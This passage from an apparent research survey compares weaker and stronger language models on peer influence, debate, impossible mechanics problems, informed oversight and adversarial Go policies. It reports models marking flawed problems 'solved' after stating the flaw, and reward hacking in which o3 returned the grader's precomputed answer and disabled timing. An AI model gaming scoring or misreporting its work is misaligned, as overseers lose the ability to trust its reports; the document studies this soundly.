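Labels unrelated to ability can also affect a model's response. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models by showing them the answers of seven peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when a label placed the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6% when it placed them in another group. The groups could be AI and human, different model families, or blue and green. When the peers were labelled as the other colour, the models adopted the wrong answer only 4.2% of the time.

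When one peer from another group gave the correct answer, the models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time. So a correct answer from an outsider may backfire, which could matter when the outsider is a weaker model from another company. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. None of the labels described the peers as weaker, and the majority was always wrong, so the study doesn't show whether the same labels would also stop a model from accepting a correction.

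### When the first answer stays in view

Ni also tested how much a model's earlier answer affects its response to advice. He used 100 questions that Qwen3.5-27B got right in only three to five of the seven preliminary tests. He recorded the model's first answer, then gave it a note from "another participant", with or without an argument. In some runs, the model saw its first reasoning and answer again before the note.

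| Note from the other participant | First answer hidden: wrong answers corrected | First answer hidden: right answers abandoned | First answer shown: wrong answers corrected | First answer shown: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.2% | 27.6% | 23.3% | 1.9% |
| Answer with an argument | 95.0% | 40.2% | 71.4% | 20.5% |

Showing the first answer made the model more likely to keep its answer, whether right or wrong. When the note gave no argument, this cut corrections from 80.2% to 23.3%. The model corrected wrong answers much more often when the note explained why the other answer was right.

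This effect doesn't seem to depend on the model treating the first answer as its own. When Ni presented the same reasoning as another participant's solution, the model kept right answers about as often. It may be following whatever worked solution is already in the conversation.

A peer's reasoning may be more useful to a model before it has finished its own. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), several copies of a model worked on the same problem and regularly sent each other short summaries of their progress. On one competition math problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B was right in 8 of 32 attempts without the summaries and 20 of 32 with them. Thirteen attempts went from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. Across a set of competition problems, the share of exchanges that changed a copy's approach peaked at 18% after about 8,000 tokens and fell to 6% by 24,000.

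The summaries helped even when every copy began with the opening of a solution that had ended in a wrong answer. When the researchers tested this on ten problems with a 14-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was 28.75% without the summaries and 41.88% with them. The copies were equally strong and could check each other's mathematics, so the result is consistent with Hussain and Nielbo's finding that reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer.

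### Debates between unequal models

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied debates between models of different strengths. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest, followed by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Groups of three answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated this five times. In each of two rounds of debate, every model read the others' answers and reasoning and then updated its own. The table shows how often the group's majority vote was right before and after the debate.

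| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone, no debate | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |
| Three copies of GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
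| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

The biggest losses came from voting rather than debate. With two Mistral models in the group, the vote before the debate scored 16.8 points lower on MMLU than GPT-4o-mini alone, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. The debate lowered the score by another 7 points.

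The groups with two copies of GPT-4o-mini are more informative because the single weaker model can't outvote the two copies. Debating with Mistral lowered these groups' scores by 0.4 to 2.2 points, which is small compared with the standard errors, mostly between 1 and 3 points. The weaker model may have had little influence, or it may have caused corrections and new errors that nearly cancelled out. Wynn and colleagues report that models often switched from right to wrong answers after reading their peers' reasoning, but a group score can't show how often the stronger model did so.

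The debate sometimes helped. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models gained 4.4 points on GSM8K, but this only brought it back to about the level of GPT-4o-mini alone. Only one of the 15 mixed-group results after the debate was above GPT-4o-mini's own score (94.6% against 93.2%), and three copies of GPT-4o-mini did about as well. These results give little reason to add a weaker model to the debate, at least for models of this generation.

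### The dispute over Mixture-of-Agents

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) proposed a way to combine models without a debate. Several proposer models answer the same request, and an aggregator model reads their answers and writes a new one. The paper found that combining answers from different models worked better than combining repeated answers from one. It is often cited for the claim that a model can improve by reading other models' answers, even when those answers are worse than its own.

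*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit came from different models or just from more answers. It used the same six proposers on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The best proposer won 53.1% of comparisons on its own and the worst 25.4%. Combining answers from all six raised the win rate to 59.1%, but combining six answers from the best proposer raised it to 65.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that the 2024 paper reached a different conclusion because it used a weaker model for its repeated answers.

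These win rates measure a judge's preferences. The researchers also used tests with right answers, including a corrected set of 3,000 MMLU questions. On those questions, the aggregator, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, scored 66.2% alone, higher than the other two proposers, a coding model (60.9%) and a mathematics model (54.4%).

When the aggregator read six answers from these two weaker models and none of its own, it scored between 65.4% and 66.3%, depending on the mix. So the weaker answers didn't improve its score, but they didn't lower it to the weaker models' level either. Reading six of its own answers raised its score to 69.0%. The best mix, with four of its own answers and one from each weaker model, reached 68.9%, only about three fewer questions correct. The stronger model therefore benefited from reading several answers without needing any from a weaker model.

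Mixing did slightly better in a combined test where each of the three models was best at one part, but only two of the mixes scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Repeating the best model's answers also requires already knowing which model is best at each task. When nobody knows this, including several models protects against choosing the wrong one.

### What a change of answer shows

Qu and colleagues tested a Qwen model that corrected nearly all of its wrong answers when its peers were right, but also abandoned nearly all of its right answers when its peers were wrong. A change of answer is evidence that a model recognizes the right answer only if the model switches to right answers more readily than to wrong ones.

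On MMLU, the models in Hussain and Nielbo's study accepted a right answer from unanimous peers 59.6% of the time and a wrong one only 22.8% of the time. This difference could arise even if the models can't tell whether their peers are right. Models are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they may give up the wrong ones more easily whatever the peers propose.

A fairer test uses only questions the model first got wrong, and compares how often peers can move it to the right answer and to a different wrong one. In Qu and colleagues' results, four models switched to the right answer in 52.7% of these cases when peers unanimously proposed it, and to another wrong answer in 56.8% when peers proposed that instead. This gives no evidence that the models could distinguish right answers from wrong ones when peers proposed them.

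Ni's second experiment gives better evidence of recognition in a newer model. He used 100 questions that Qwen3.5-27B sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the difference in difficulty should be smaller. With its first answer in view, the model corrected 8.5% of its wrong answers without advice and 71.4% after a note with a true argument, an increase of about 63 points. A false argument increased the share of right answers it abandoned by only about 19 points. The model was probably judging the arguments to some extent, although false ones still sometimes misled it.

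## When the stronger model notices the problem and answers wrongly anyway

A model can notice a problem and still submit an answer that ignores it. Unlike the models in the previous section, which were reacting to another participant's answer, each model here works alone, and its final answer conflicts with what it wrote earlier in its reply.

Yang and Wang (2026) studied this in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, using mechanics problems, some of which have no solution. In this section, recognising a flaw means stating it, rather than picking the better of two answers.

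### Problems with an impossible twin

Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of problems. Each pair consists of a valid problem and a copy made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption, such as a load greater than the one at which the beam collapses. Each reply had to end with numerical answers and a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt didn't warn the models that a problem might be flawed.

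The researchers solved every problem with two separate numerical methods and kept it only if the results agreed to one part in a million. For three of the five types of problem, they also checked the planted flaws with OpenSees, an independent program for simulating structures, which confirmed them all. A fixed program marked the models' answers, so no model judge affected the scores.

They scored rejecting impossible problems separately from solving valid ones. A rejection meant a "cannot solve" status or a missing answer. If a model can't solve the valid twin of an impossible problem, it may have missed the flaw because the mechanics were too hard. If it rejects the valid twin as well, its rejection of the impossible problem is little evidence that it noticed the flaw. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 valid ones, and each time it cited only the difficulty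 of calculating by hand.

### One beam, four replies

In one pair, a 7.8-metre beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. A heavy load near the right end tips the beam, so the left end rises by 3.49 mm. In the valid version, a gauge at the left end shows this rise. In the impossible version, the gauge shows that the left end fell by 2.84 mm, which contradicts the rest of the data.

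GPT-6 Astra calculated the rise, pointed out that it contradicted the gauge and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also noted the contradiction, but it ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that the gauge "directly confirms the left end remains in contact", so it considered the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the gauge reading and based its answer on it.

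Astra and Fable both recognised the flaw, but software that reads only the status would treat Fable's reply like Haiku's.

### How often recognition and status disagreed

The table compares eight of the models. The first column of results comes from a separate set of 25 valid problems. A model recognised a flaw if it named the flaw when rejecting the problem, or stated it in a reply marked "solved".

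| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Flaws recognised (of 30) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 30 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 30 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 30 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 26 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 they answered a corrected problem. In eight of those 11, they ignored the contradictory gauge. In two, they replaced an impossible load with the largest one the beam could carry, and in one, they treated a joint as loose although the problem said it was tight. In the twelfth reply, Opus 5 gave a number that matched no possible state of the beam.

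Correcting the problem can be reasonable, since an engineer might also distrust a gauge that contradicts the mechanics. Someone who read Fable's whole reply would see what it had done. The error is reporting that the original problem was solved. Eight of the 12 cases involve the same kind of gauge, so the 12 are weak evidence of how often this happens with other problems. On 20 pairs of simpler problems, the same three models missed 23 flaws and stated only 11 of them.

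Three AI models judged whether each reply stated the flaw. GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 rated the replies without knowing which model had written them, and Astra settled their disagreements. The two raters agreed closely (kappa 0.89), but they could have made the same mistakes, and all three models were also among those tested. The evidence that models answered a corrected problem is stronger, because Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions to the corrected problems.

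The earlier formula for the stronger model's score assumes that a model always acts on what it recognises. Opus 4.8 recognised the flaw in 15 problems but rejected only seven of them. In five of the other eight, it stated the flaw but still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

Its results also show that a model's solving ability can be a poor predictor of whether it rejects impossible problems. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones and Opus 4.8 rejected only seven. So GPT-5.5, the weaker solver, was right on at least 21 impossible problems that Opus 4.8 got wrong.

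The three-problem difference in solving is less certain. Three of GPT-5.5's failures came from stalled connections, so the models may have been equally good at these problems. But Opus 4.8 also solved more of the valid twins, 25 to 18, and stalled connections can explain at most three of that seven-problem difference. The difference in rejection remains when we count only the pairs whose valid twin the model had solved. GPT-5.5 rejected the impossible twin in 16 of 18 such pairs, and Opus 4.8 in five of 25.

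Most of Opus 4.8's failures had another cause, though. In 15 of the 23 impossible problems it accepted, it either didn't check for the flaw or checked and drew the wrong conclusion.

### Offering a different status

"Cannot solve" is an awkward answer for a model to give when it has just solved a corrected version of the problem. Yang and Wang therefore retested four Claude models with the label "flawed" instead, and asked them for the type of defect and a reason. They reran the original format at the same time for comparison.

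| Model | Pairs | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new format made three of the four models reject significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four solved fewer valid ones. Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve and got one fewer pair right. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems, which explains only part of the drop in valid problems they solved. A developer who tested only impossible problems would have missed this drop.

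The improvement for Opus 5 may be exaggerated. With the original format, it rejected only 12 of the problems in this comparison, but 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in three earlier runs. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or its results vary a lot. Sonnet 5's baseline is also unreliable, because six of its 16 replies to impossible problems never arrived and counted as failures to reject.

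The new format may also have helped models find flaws they hadn't noticed before. In the first test, Opus 4.8 didn't mention the flaw in most of the flawed problems it got wrong, but it rejected all 30 problems when it could call them flawed. Being asked for a defect type probably prompted it to look for one.

### Calculating a limit and accepting a load beyond it

A model might accept an impossible load because it can't calculate the limit accurately enough. In a companion study, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, tested this with 12 models and two kinds of problem, a beam that can collapse and a spinning disk that can burst. They set each load or speed at a known distance from its limit:

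margin = (stated load or speed ÷ limit) − 1.

In one problem, a beam could carry at most 1.701 times its basic load, but the problem specified 2.211 times, about 30% more. Three of the four requested quantities don't depend on the specified load, so they can still be answered. The fourth, the bending moment left in the beam after loading and unloading, has no answer because the beam would have collapsed. Opus 5 stated that the load exceeded the limit, but still gave the moment for the largest load the beam could carry and reported "solved".

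Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most two of 20 impossible beams but solved at least 19 of 20 valid ones. In separate questions about only the load limit, every model's median error was at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload. Poor calculation therefore can't explain why the three models accepted loads 10% or 30% beyond the limit.

The three models gave 74 answers to problems about impossible beams and disks. In 27 of them, all from the two Opus models, the model stated that the load or speed in the problem was too high or gave a limit below it. Another 29 changed the problem in a way that could make it solvable, and the other 18 showed no sign of a check.

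Some of the changes may have come from an ambiguity in the problem. Two beam sections of different strength meet at the middle support, and the problem didn't say that the weaker one sets the limit there, as it does in standard theory. If the stronger one set the limit, 14 of the 20 beams would be possible. When Yang and Wang stated the rule and said that the data were exact, Opus 5 rejected five beams instead of none. It still accepted the other 15, though in 13 of those replies it said that the load was impossible.

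The researchers then tested the models on new beams and disks with two prompts. One asked for the full set of answers and told the model to decline if any answer had no valid value. The other asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. When asked for full answers, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted six of 20. When asked only about feasibility, both models rejected every impossible design, including those they had accepted when giving full answers, and rejected none of the valid ones.

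The difference was clearest close to the limit. When giving full answers, Opus 5 rejected none of the ten beams whose loads were 0.03% or 0.1% too high. When asked the feasibility question, it rejected all ten and accepted the valid beams that were equally close to the limit. The two questions were in separate conversations, so this doesn't prove that it noticed the problem each time it gave a full answer. But it stated the violation in ten of its 21 accepted replies. Gemini never mentioned the limit in its accepted replies, so there is no visible sign that it noticed the problem.

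A fixed text rule classified the replies, and no person checked it. Another model coded a sample that included 38 replies the rule had classed as stating the violation, and it agreed on all 38. But the limit it read from the reply met the required accuracy in only 32 of them (84%), just short of the researchers' 85% standard for agreement.

Not every strong model behaved like this. In the main tests and another set with loads and speeds closer to the limit, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems and Astra rejected 69. None of them rejected a valid one.

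### Why a model might report "solved"

One possible explanation is that a model answers anyway because a single "cannot solve" status would also discard the answers that are still valid. If so, it should reject fewer problems when more of the requested answers are valid. Yang and Wang predicted that requesting three more valid answers would reduce Opus 5's rejections by at least 30 percentage points, but rejections rose from 14 of 20 to 18 of 20. Giving each answer its own status helped with the original beams but had no consistent effect on new designs.

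Training and testing may also reward answers over refusals. Many tests give no credit for declining to answer, so a guess can only help. Yang and Wang tried a prompt that awarded one point for a correct answer, took away nine for a wrong one and gave zero for "cannot solve". If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

which is positive only when *p* is above 90%.

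With this prompt, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of five, and Opus 5 rejected all 18 instead of nine. Only the result for Opus 4.8 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The prompt also made other models perform worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, declined 16 of 20 valid beams. Because the prompt both changes the scoring and reminds the model that it can decline, this result can't show which of the two mattered.

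Access to Python didn't close the gap either. Opus 5 still accepted 28 impossible beams and disks, and in 22 of these cases its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

### Reward hacking that the model acknowledges

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, gives examples in which a model could describe its own behaviour as something the user did not want. Reward hacking that looks like a misunderstanding may therefore not be one.

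In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it instead of computing its own. The program also disabled part of the timing system, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its reward-hacking plans adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

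On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its actions did match the user's intention. This makes the ten "no" answers more convincing, since o3 didn't answer "no" on every task. But METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan. Like the feasibility question, this shows that the model could make the right judgement when asked, not that it had done so while planning.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way. On the task METR used for this test, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most of its 20 attempts with each instruction.

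o3 is now an old model, but the behaviour has continued. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI reviewed and approved the report before publication. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the effect on the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person if the model can complete such tasks half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

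A high cheating rate doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol knew it was breaking the rules. But in Yang and Wang's first study, the same model rejected all 30 impossible problems and no valid ones. So a model that correctly reports whether engineering problems can be solved may still submit misleading results on other tasks.

### Reading only the final status

An automated system usually keeps a model's final answer and discards the rest of the reply, so it can miss that the model noticed a flaw in the problem. Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 together gave 90 replies to impossible problems. In 78 of them, the status alone shows the flaw. Another six state the flaw in a short "reason" field next to the answer, which software can also read. The last six mention it only in the text.

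GPT-5.5 solved fewer valid problems than Fable 5.1, but it rejected all six impossible problems that had a contradictory gauge. Fable marked two of these as solved, even though it had stated the contradiction in its replies. An evaluator who used Fable's final answers as the key would mark GPT-5.5's correct rejections of those two problems as wrong.

A judge's verdict can hide the same kind of disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, stood by answers even though it had identified their citations as invented. A table of verdicts would show only that the false answer won.

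Keeping the full reply helps only when the model has written down what it noticed. It would have revealed the flaw in many of the Opus models' replies, but not in the Gemini 3.8 Flash replies that never mentioned the limit. For those designs, Gemini identified the problem only when the researchers asked separately about feasibility.

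## When the weaker model knows something the stronger one cannot check

A model that notices a problem but still answers wrongly has the information it needs. When only the weaker model has the information, the stronger one may be unable to get it, and then can't tell whether the weaker model's answer is right, however carefully it reads the answer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called a version of this difficulty the informed oversight problem. It concerns training where an overseer scores a weaker agent's outputs and the agent learns to produce whatever scores highest.

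### The informed oversight problem

*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output *y* with a true value of U(*y*), and B gives A a reward of B(*y*). Since A tries to maximize its reward, B's rewards should lead A to produce outputs with a high true value.

This works if B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, which means that A can't predict B's errors. If E_A stands for A's best estimate given everything it knows, then for every output A might choose,

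E_A[B(*y*)] = E_A[U(*y*)].

A then gains nothing by looking for outputs that B overrates, because it can't tell which ones they are.

B may be far more capable than A and still fail to meet this condition, because A may have used information that B doesn't have. In Christiano's example, B wants A to make original art. Suppose B would give 10 points to an original painting of a certain quality and 0 to a copy, and about 5% of such paintings are copies. If B sees only the painting, its best estimate is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. But A copied this one from an obscure picture, so A knows its true value is 0. If A's own original work would earn 6 points, A will learn from these rewards to copy.

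B could be a better painter and critic than A and still make this mistake, because avoiding it requires knowing the picture A copied. If B lowered its scores for all such paintings, it would underrate the originals.

Sometimes B can recover the missing information. If A looked up pictures while it worked, B can check which ones. If A memorised the picture during training, the information is somewhere in A's parameters, and B would need new techniques to find it.

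### A secret that greater ability doesn't reveal

Arbital also gives a computational example, which avoids questions of taste. It uses a one-way function, O, such as SHA-256, which turns a string of bits into another string of 256 bits. O is quick to calculate, but there is no known practical way to work back from its output to its input. An output *y* is valuable if it equals O(111*x*) for some string *x*, where 111*x* means *x* with three 1s in front. (We also have to require that *x* is short, or nearly every *y* would qualify.)

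A picks an *x*, calculates *y* and submits it. A knows that *y* is valuable, but B sees only 256 bits that look random. If *x* has 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possibilities, and B would need about 40 billion years to try them all at a trillion per second. If B were a thousand times faster, it would still need about 40 million years.

A can solve the problem by revealing *x*, which B can check with a single calculation. A commenter on the Arbital page points out that B can easily give A a reason to do this by withholding the reward until it sees *x*. The same solution works for another of Arbital's examples, in which A submits part of a Sudoku solution. B can solve the puzzle itself, but most of its solutions don't match A's part, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to a full solution. A can prove that it does by showing the rest.

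This no longer works if the goal is reversed and *y* is valuable when it does *not* equal O(111*x*) for any short *x*. An honest A would pick 256 bits at random, which almost certainly gives a valuable string. But A has nothing to reveal, because there is no short proof that no *x* produces those bits. A dishonest A could start from an *x* and calculate a worthless *y*. Revealing *x* would prove that *y* is worthless, but only A knows *x*, and A would lose its reward by revealing it.

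In Arbital's more familiar version, the task is to produce a picture of a cat that contains no hidden message. If B can't tell which pictures contain one, it has to give them all the same score.

B could ask to see A's reasoning as well as its output, but this would help only if B understood enough about how A works to interpret that reasoning. For the random string, A could use a method that proves its bits are random, but Arbital notes that this doesn't help much with very different problems. A painter, for instance, can't prove originality by painting at random.

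A stricter overseer could give a low score to any output whose merits it can't see, but A would then also learn to avoid actions that work for reasons that are hard to discover. Asking A for an explanation helps when the output is good, but A has no incentive to explain why an output is bad.

### What it means to know everything the weaker model knows

The problem would disappear if B knew everything that A knows. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tries to make this idea precise with what he calls a preliminary definition. He uses different letters, but we keep A for the weaker agent and B for the overseer.

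He starts with what B believes, which we find out by asking it. Some systems might answer dishonestly, but we want an overseer that tells us what it knows.

Asking A what it knows isn't enough, because an agent that copied a painting may deny it. Christiano therefore considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to A. We might assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move that it believes a certain line of play is good. Or if a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 if the number weren't prime, we might conclude that it knows the number is prime. "Belief" and "knowledge" here describe what a program's behaviour depends on, and don't imply that it has a mind. A method of ascribing beliefs is unreasonable if the method, rather than the program, works out the answer. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's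 Last Theorem is true, even though it would say so.

The last step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. The simplest test would require B's estimate of every quantity to be more accurate than A's, but no realistic overseer could pass it, because learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. Suppose a die has landed on 2, and someone who can't see it learns that the number is even. Two of the three even numbers are above 3, so they should raise their probability that the number is above 3 from 1/2 to 2/3, which is further from the truth.

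Christiano instead asks whether learning what A believes would ever make us depart from B's estimate. Let E_B and E_A be the estimates of B and A, and let E be our own. B epistemically dominates A if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about their beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E_B, E_A)] = E[E_B[X] | Φ(E_B, E_A)].

This means that our estimate of X is the one we expect B to give, whatever we learn about what B and A believe. "Suitable" roughly means that Φ is simple to define and depends on a limited number of estimates, which rules out some awkward cases.

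For example, B might give a statement a 90% chance of being true while A gives it 10%. If B dominates A, we should still say 90% after seeing both answers. But suppose that when the two models have given these answers in the past, only 60% of the statements have been true. A's answer then contains information that B's answer lacks, so B doesn't dominate A, even if B is much more accurate on average.

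Dominance is therefore a stricter requirement than a higher average score. In the running example, the stronger model scores 85 and the weaker one 75, but we can't tell from these scores whether the weaker model's answers contain anything the stronger one missed.

B can dominate A even if A is sometimes right where B is wrong. If B gives statements a 90% chance of being true and its estimates are sound, one in ten of those statements will still be false, and A may have labeled them false. Dominance requires only that A's beliefs don't help us predict which statements those are. Christiano says the simpler system will sometimes be "epistemically lucky", when an assumption that looks silly to the better-informed one turns out to be right.

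No single overseer can dominate every possible program, because there is always a more complex program. Christiano therefore gives each program its own overseer, and calls the family of overseers ascription universal if each one dominates its program. He is mainly interested in overseers that are only slightly more powerful than the programs they oversee. In the practical version, the overseer can also use the program as a hint, for instance by inspecting a neural network and the data it learned from.

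### Why such an overseer could rank actions

If B dominates A, we can trust B's ranking of A's possible actions. Suppose B scores each action *a* by its estimate of the action's true value, E_B[U(*a*)], and that A chooses *a*₁ over *a*₂ because it scores higher. Let Φ be the information that B scored *a*₁ higher, and let X be U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂), the difference in true value. The definition then gives

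E[U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂) | Φ] = E[E_B[U(*a*₁)] − E_B[U(*a*₂)] | Φ] > 0.

The right-hand side is positive because B's estimate is higher for *a*₁, so we should also expect *a*₁ to be better. This remains true if Φ includes A's belief that *a*₁ is worse, because B has already taken into account whatever A knows. In the painting example, an overseer that dominated A would know about the copying and would no longer give the copy 9.5 points.

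The argument depends on A choosing the action with the highest score, but after training, A may encounter a situation in which it doesn't. Dominance during training doesn't prevent this, because B has only the information A has at that point, and that information may not include what A would do later.

### Objections to the definition

Dominance depends on our own beliefs, so a judge who knows too little might trust an untrustworthy overseer. Christiano accepts that the definition can't guarantee that A won't trick B, and implies only that we don't expect A to succeed. He considers this good enough because we worry about an AI when we expect something bad to happen, and dominance removes that expectation. The condition is also more demanding than it looks, since we must still trust B whatever we might learn about what A and B believe.

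A commenter on Christiano's post objected that some of his proposals would judge dominance from a perspective that leaves out much of what we know. Christiano replied with the case of someone who learns that they would expect an AI to do good if they knew little chemistry. The AI might still cause a disaster that a chemist would foresee, but he thinks the person should be reassured overall. This is the weaker of his two replies, since an overseer should catch that kind of disaster. He also concedes that a better definition wouldn't lead to such roundabout statements.

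The definition also requires B to know every fact that we know. If we secretly think of a random number, B can't estimate it as well as we can, so B fails the test for a reason unrelated to A. A commenter suggested a weaker condition, which only requires us to agree that learning more about what A and B believe wouldn't change our estimate of X once we know B's.

Christiano answered with a counterexample, restated here with two boxes. B and A both know that the first box is empty and the second contains $100. We don't know what the boxes contain, but we have secretly chosen the second one, and X is the amount in it. B doesn't know which box we chose, so it estimates X at $50. If we then learn that B believes the second box contains $100, our estimate rises to $100. The weaker condition therefore fails too, although B knows everything that A knows. Christiano would like a definition without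 this requirement, but he doesn't offer one.

Another commenter doubted that we can work out a system's beliefs from its outputs, arguing that the beliefs we find depend on how we interpret the system. The definition partly allows for this, because B has to dominate A under every reasonable interpretation. When a different commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, Christiano answered that he doesn't assume there is a fact of the matter. We can ascribe arbitrary beliefs to such a program without making it harder to dominate, because those beliefs contain no accurate information for B to miss. But the definition still depends on what counts as reasonable, which he calls its biggest source of informality.

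The hardest cases may be programs that work well although nobody can explain why. If a program instead reasons in recognisable steps, the stronger model can follow them. For example, if the program predicts people's behaviour from premises such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", the stronger model can check whether the premises explain past data, come to accept them and draw the same conclusions.

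Christiano contrasts this with a program that forecasts the stock market using a large table of numbers, in which each row stands for some unknown property of the world. B can learn from the program's record that its forecasts are good, but B would have to work out what the rows mean to learn what else the program knows. Christiano hopes a sufficiently good reasoner could do this, but he calls his argument speculative and thinks none of the practical systems he lists would be universal without additional mechanisms.

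### Weak programs that beat a superhuman Go player

In the examples so far, B was missing something that A knew. A stronger system can also fail to understand something it can see. Go is a good test of this because both players can see the whole board. They take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mostly by playing against itself. They trained programs called adversaries by having them play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could also run KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

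The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, then passed as well. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, although its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it couldn't lose this way, and trained another adversary. This one tricked KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of its stones. The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games in which KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With 10 million steps per move, the original KataGo still lost 72% of its games.

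The adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they are poor Go players and most amateurs can beat them. KataGo is still much stronger against opponents in general, so losing to an adversary doesn't make it the worse player. This differs from a test question that only the weaker model gets right, because a win at Go can depend entirely on the opponent's mistakes, while a correct answer is correct no matter who else is answering.

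KataGo's mistakes are real, though. Its network estimates its chance of winning from any position, and its search uses these estimates to choose moves. Since KataGo repeatedly lost stones to the same kind of capture, it presumably overestimated its chances in the positions that led there. Anyone using its estimates to follow such a game could be misled about who was ahead. In Christiano's terms, KataGo doesn't dominate the adversary, because if we knew that the adversary was building its ring trap and that KataGo still gave itself a high chance of winning, we would bet on the adversary.

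The researchers trained the adversaries to find KataGo's worst weaknesses, which an ordinary weak player would be unlikely to discover alone. These win rates therefore don't show how often a weaker player would normally beat KataGo. But once the trick was known, human experts could use it to beat several superhuman programs.

### What later defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. KataGo's developers had already tried one, starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing the ring trap. For another, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table shows how often adversaries beat the defended versions.

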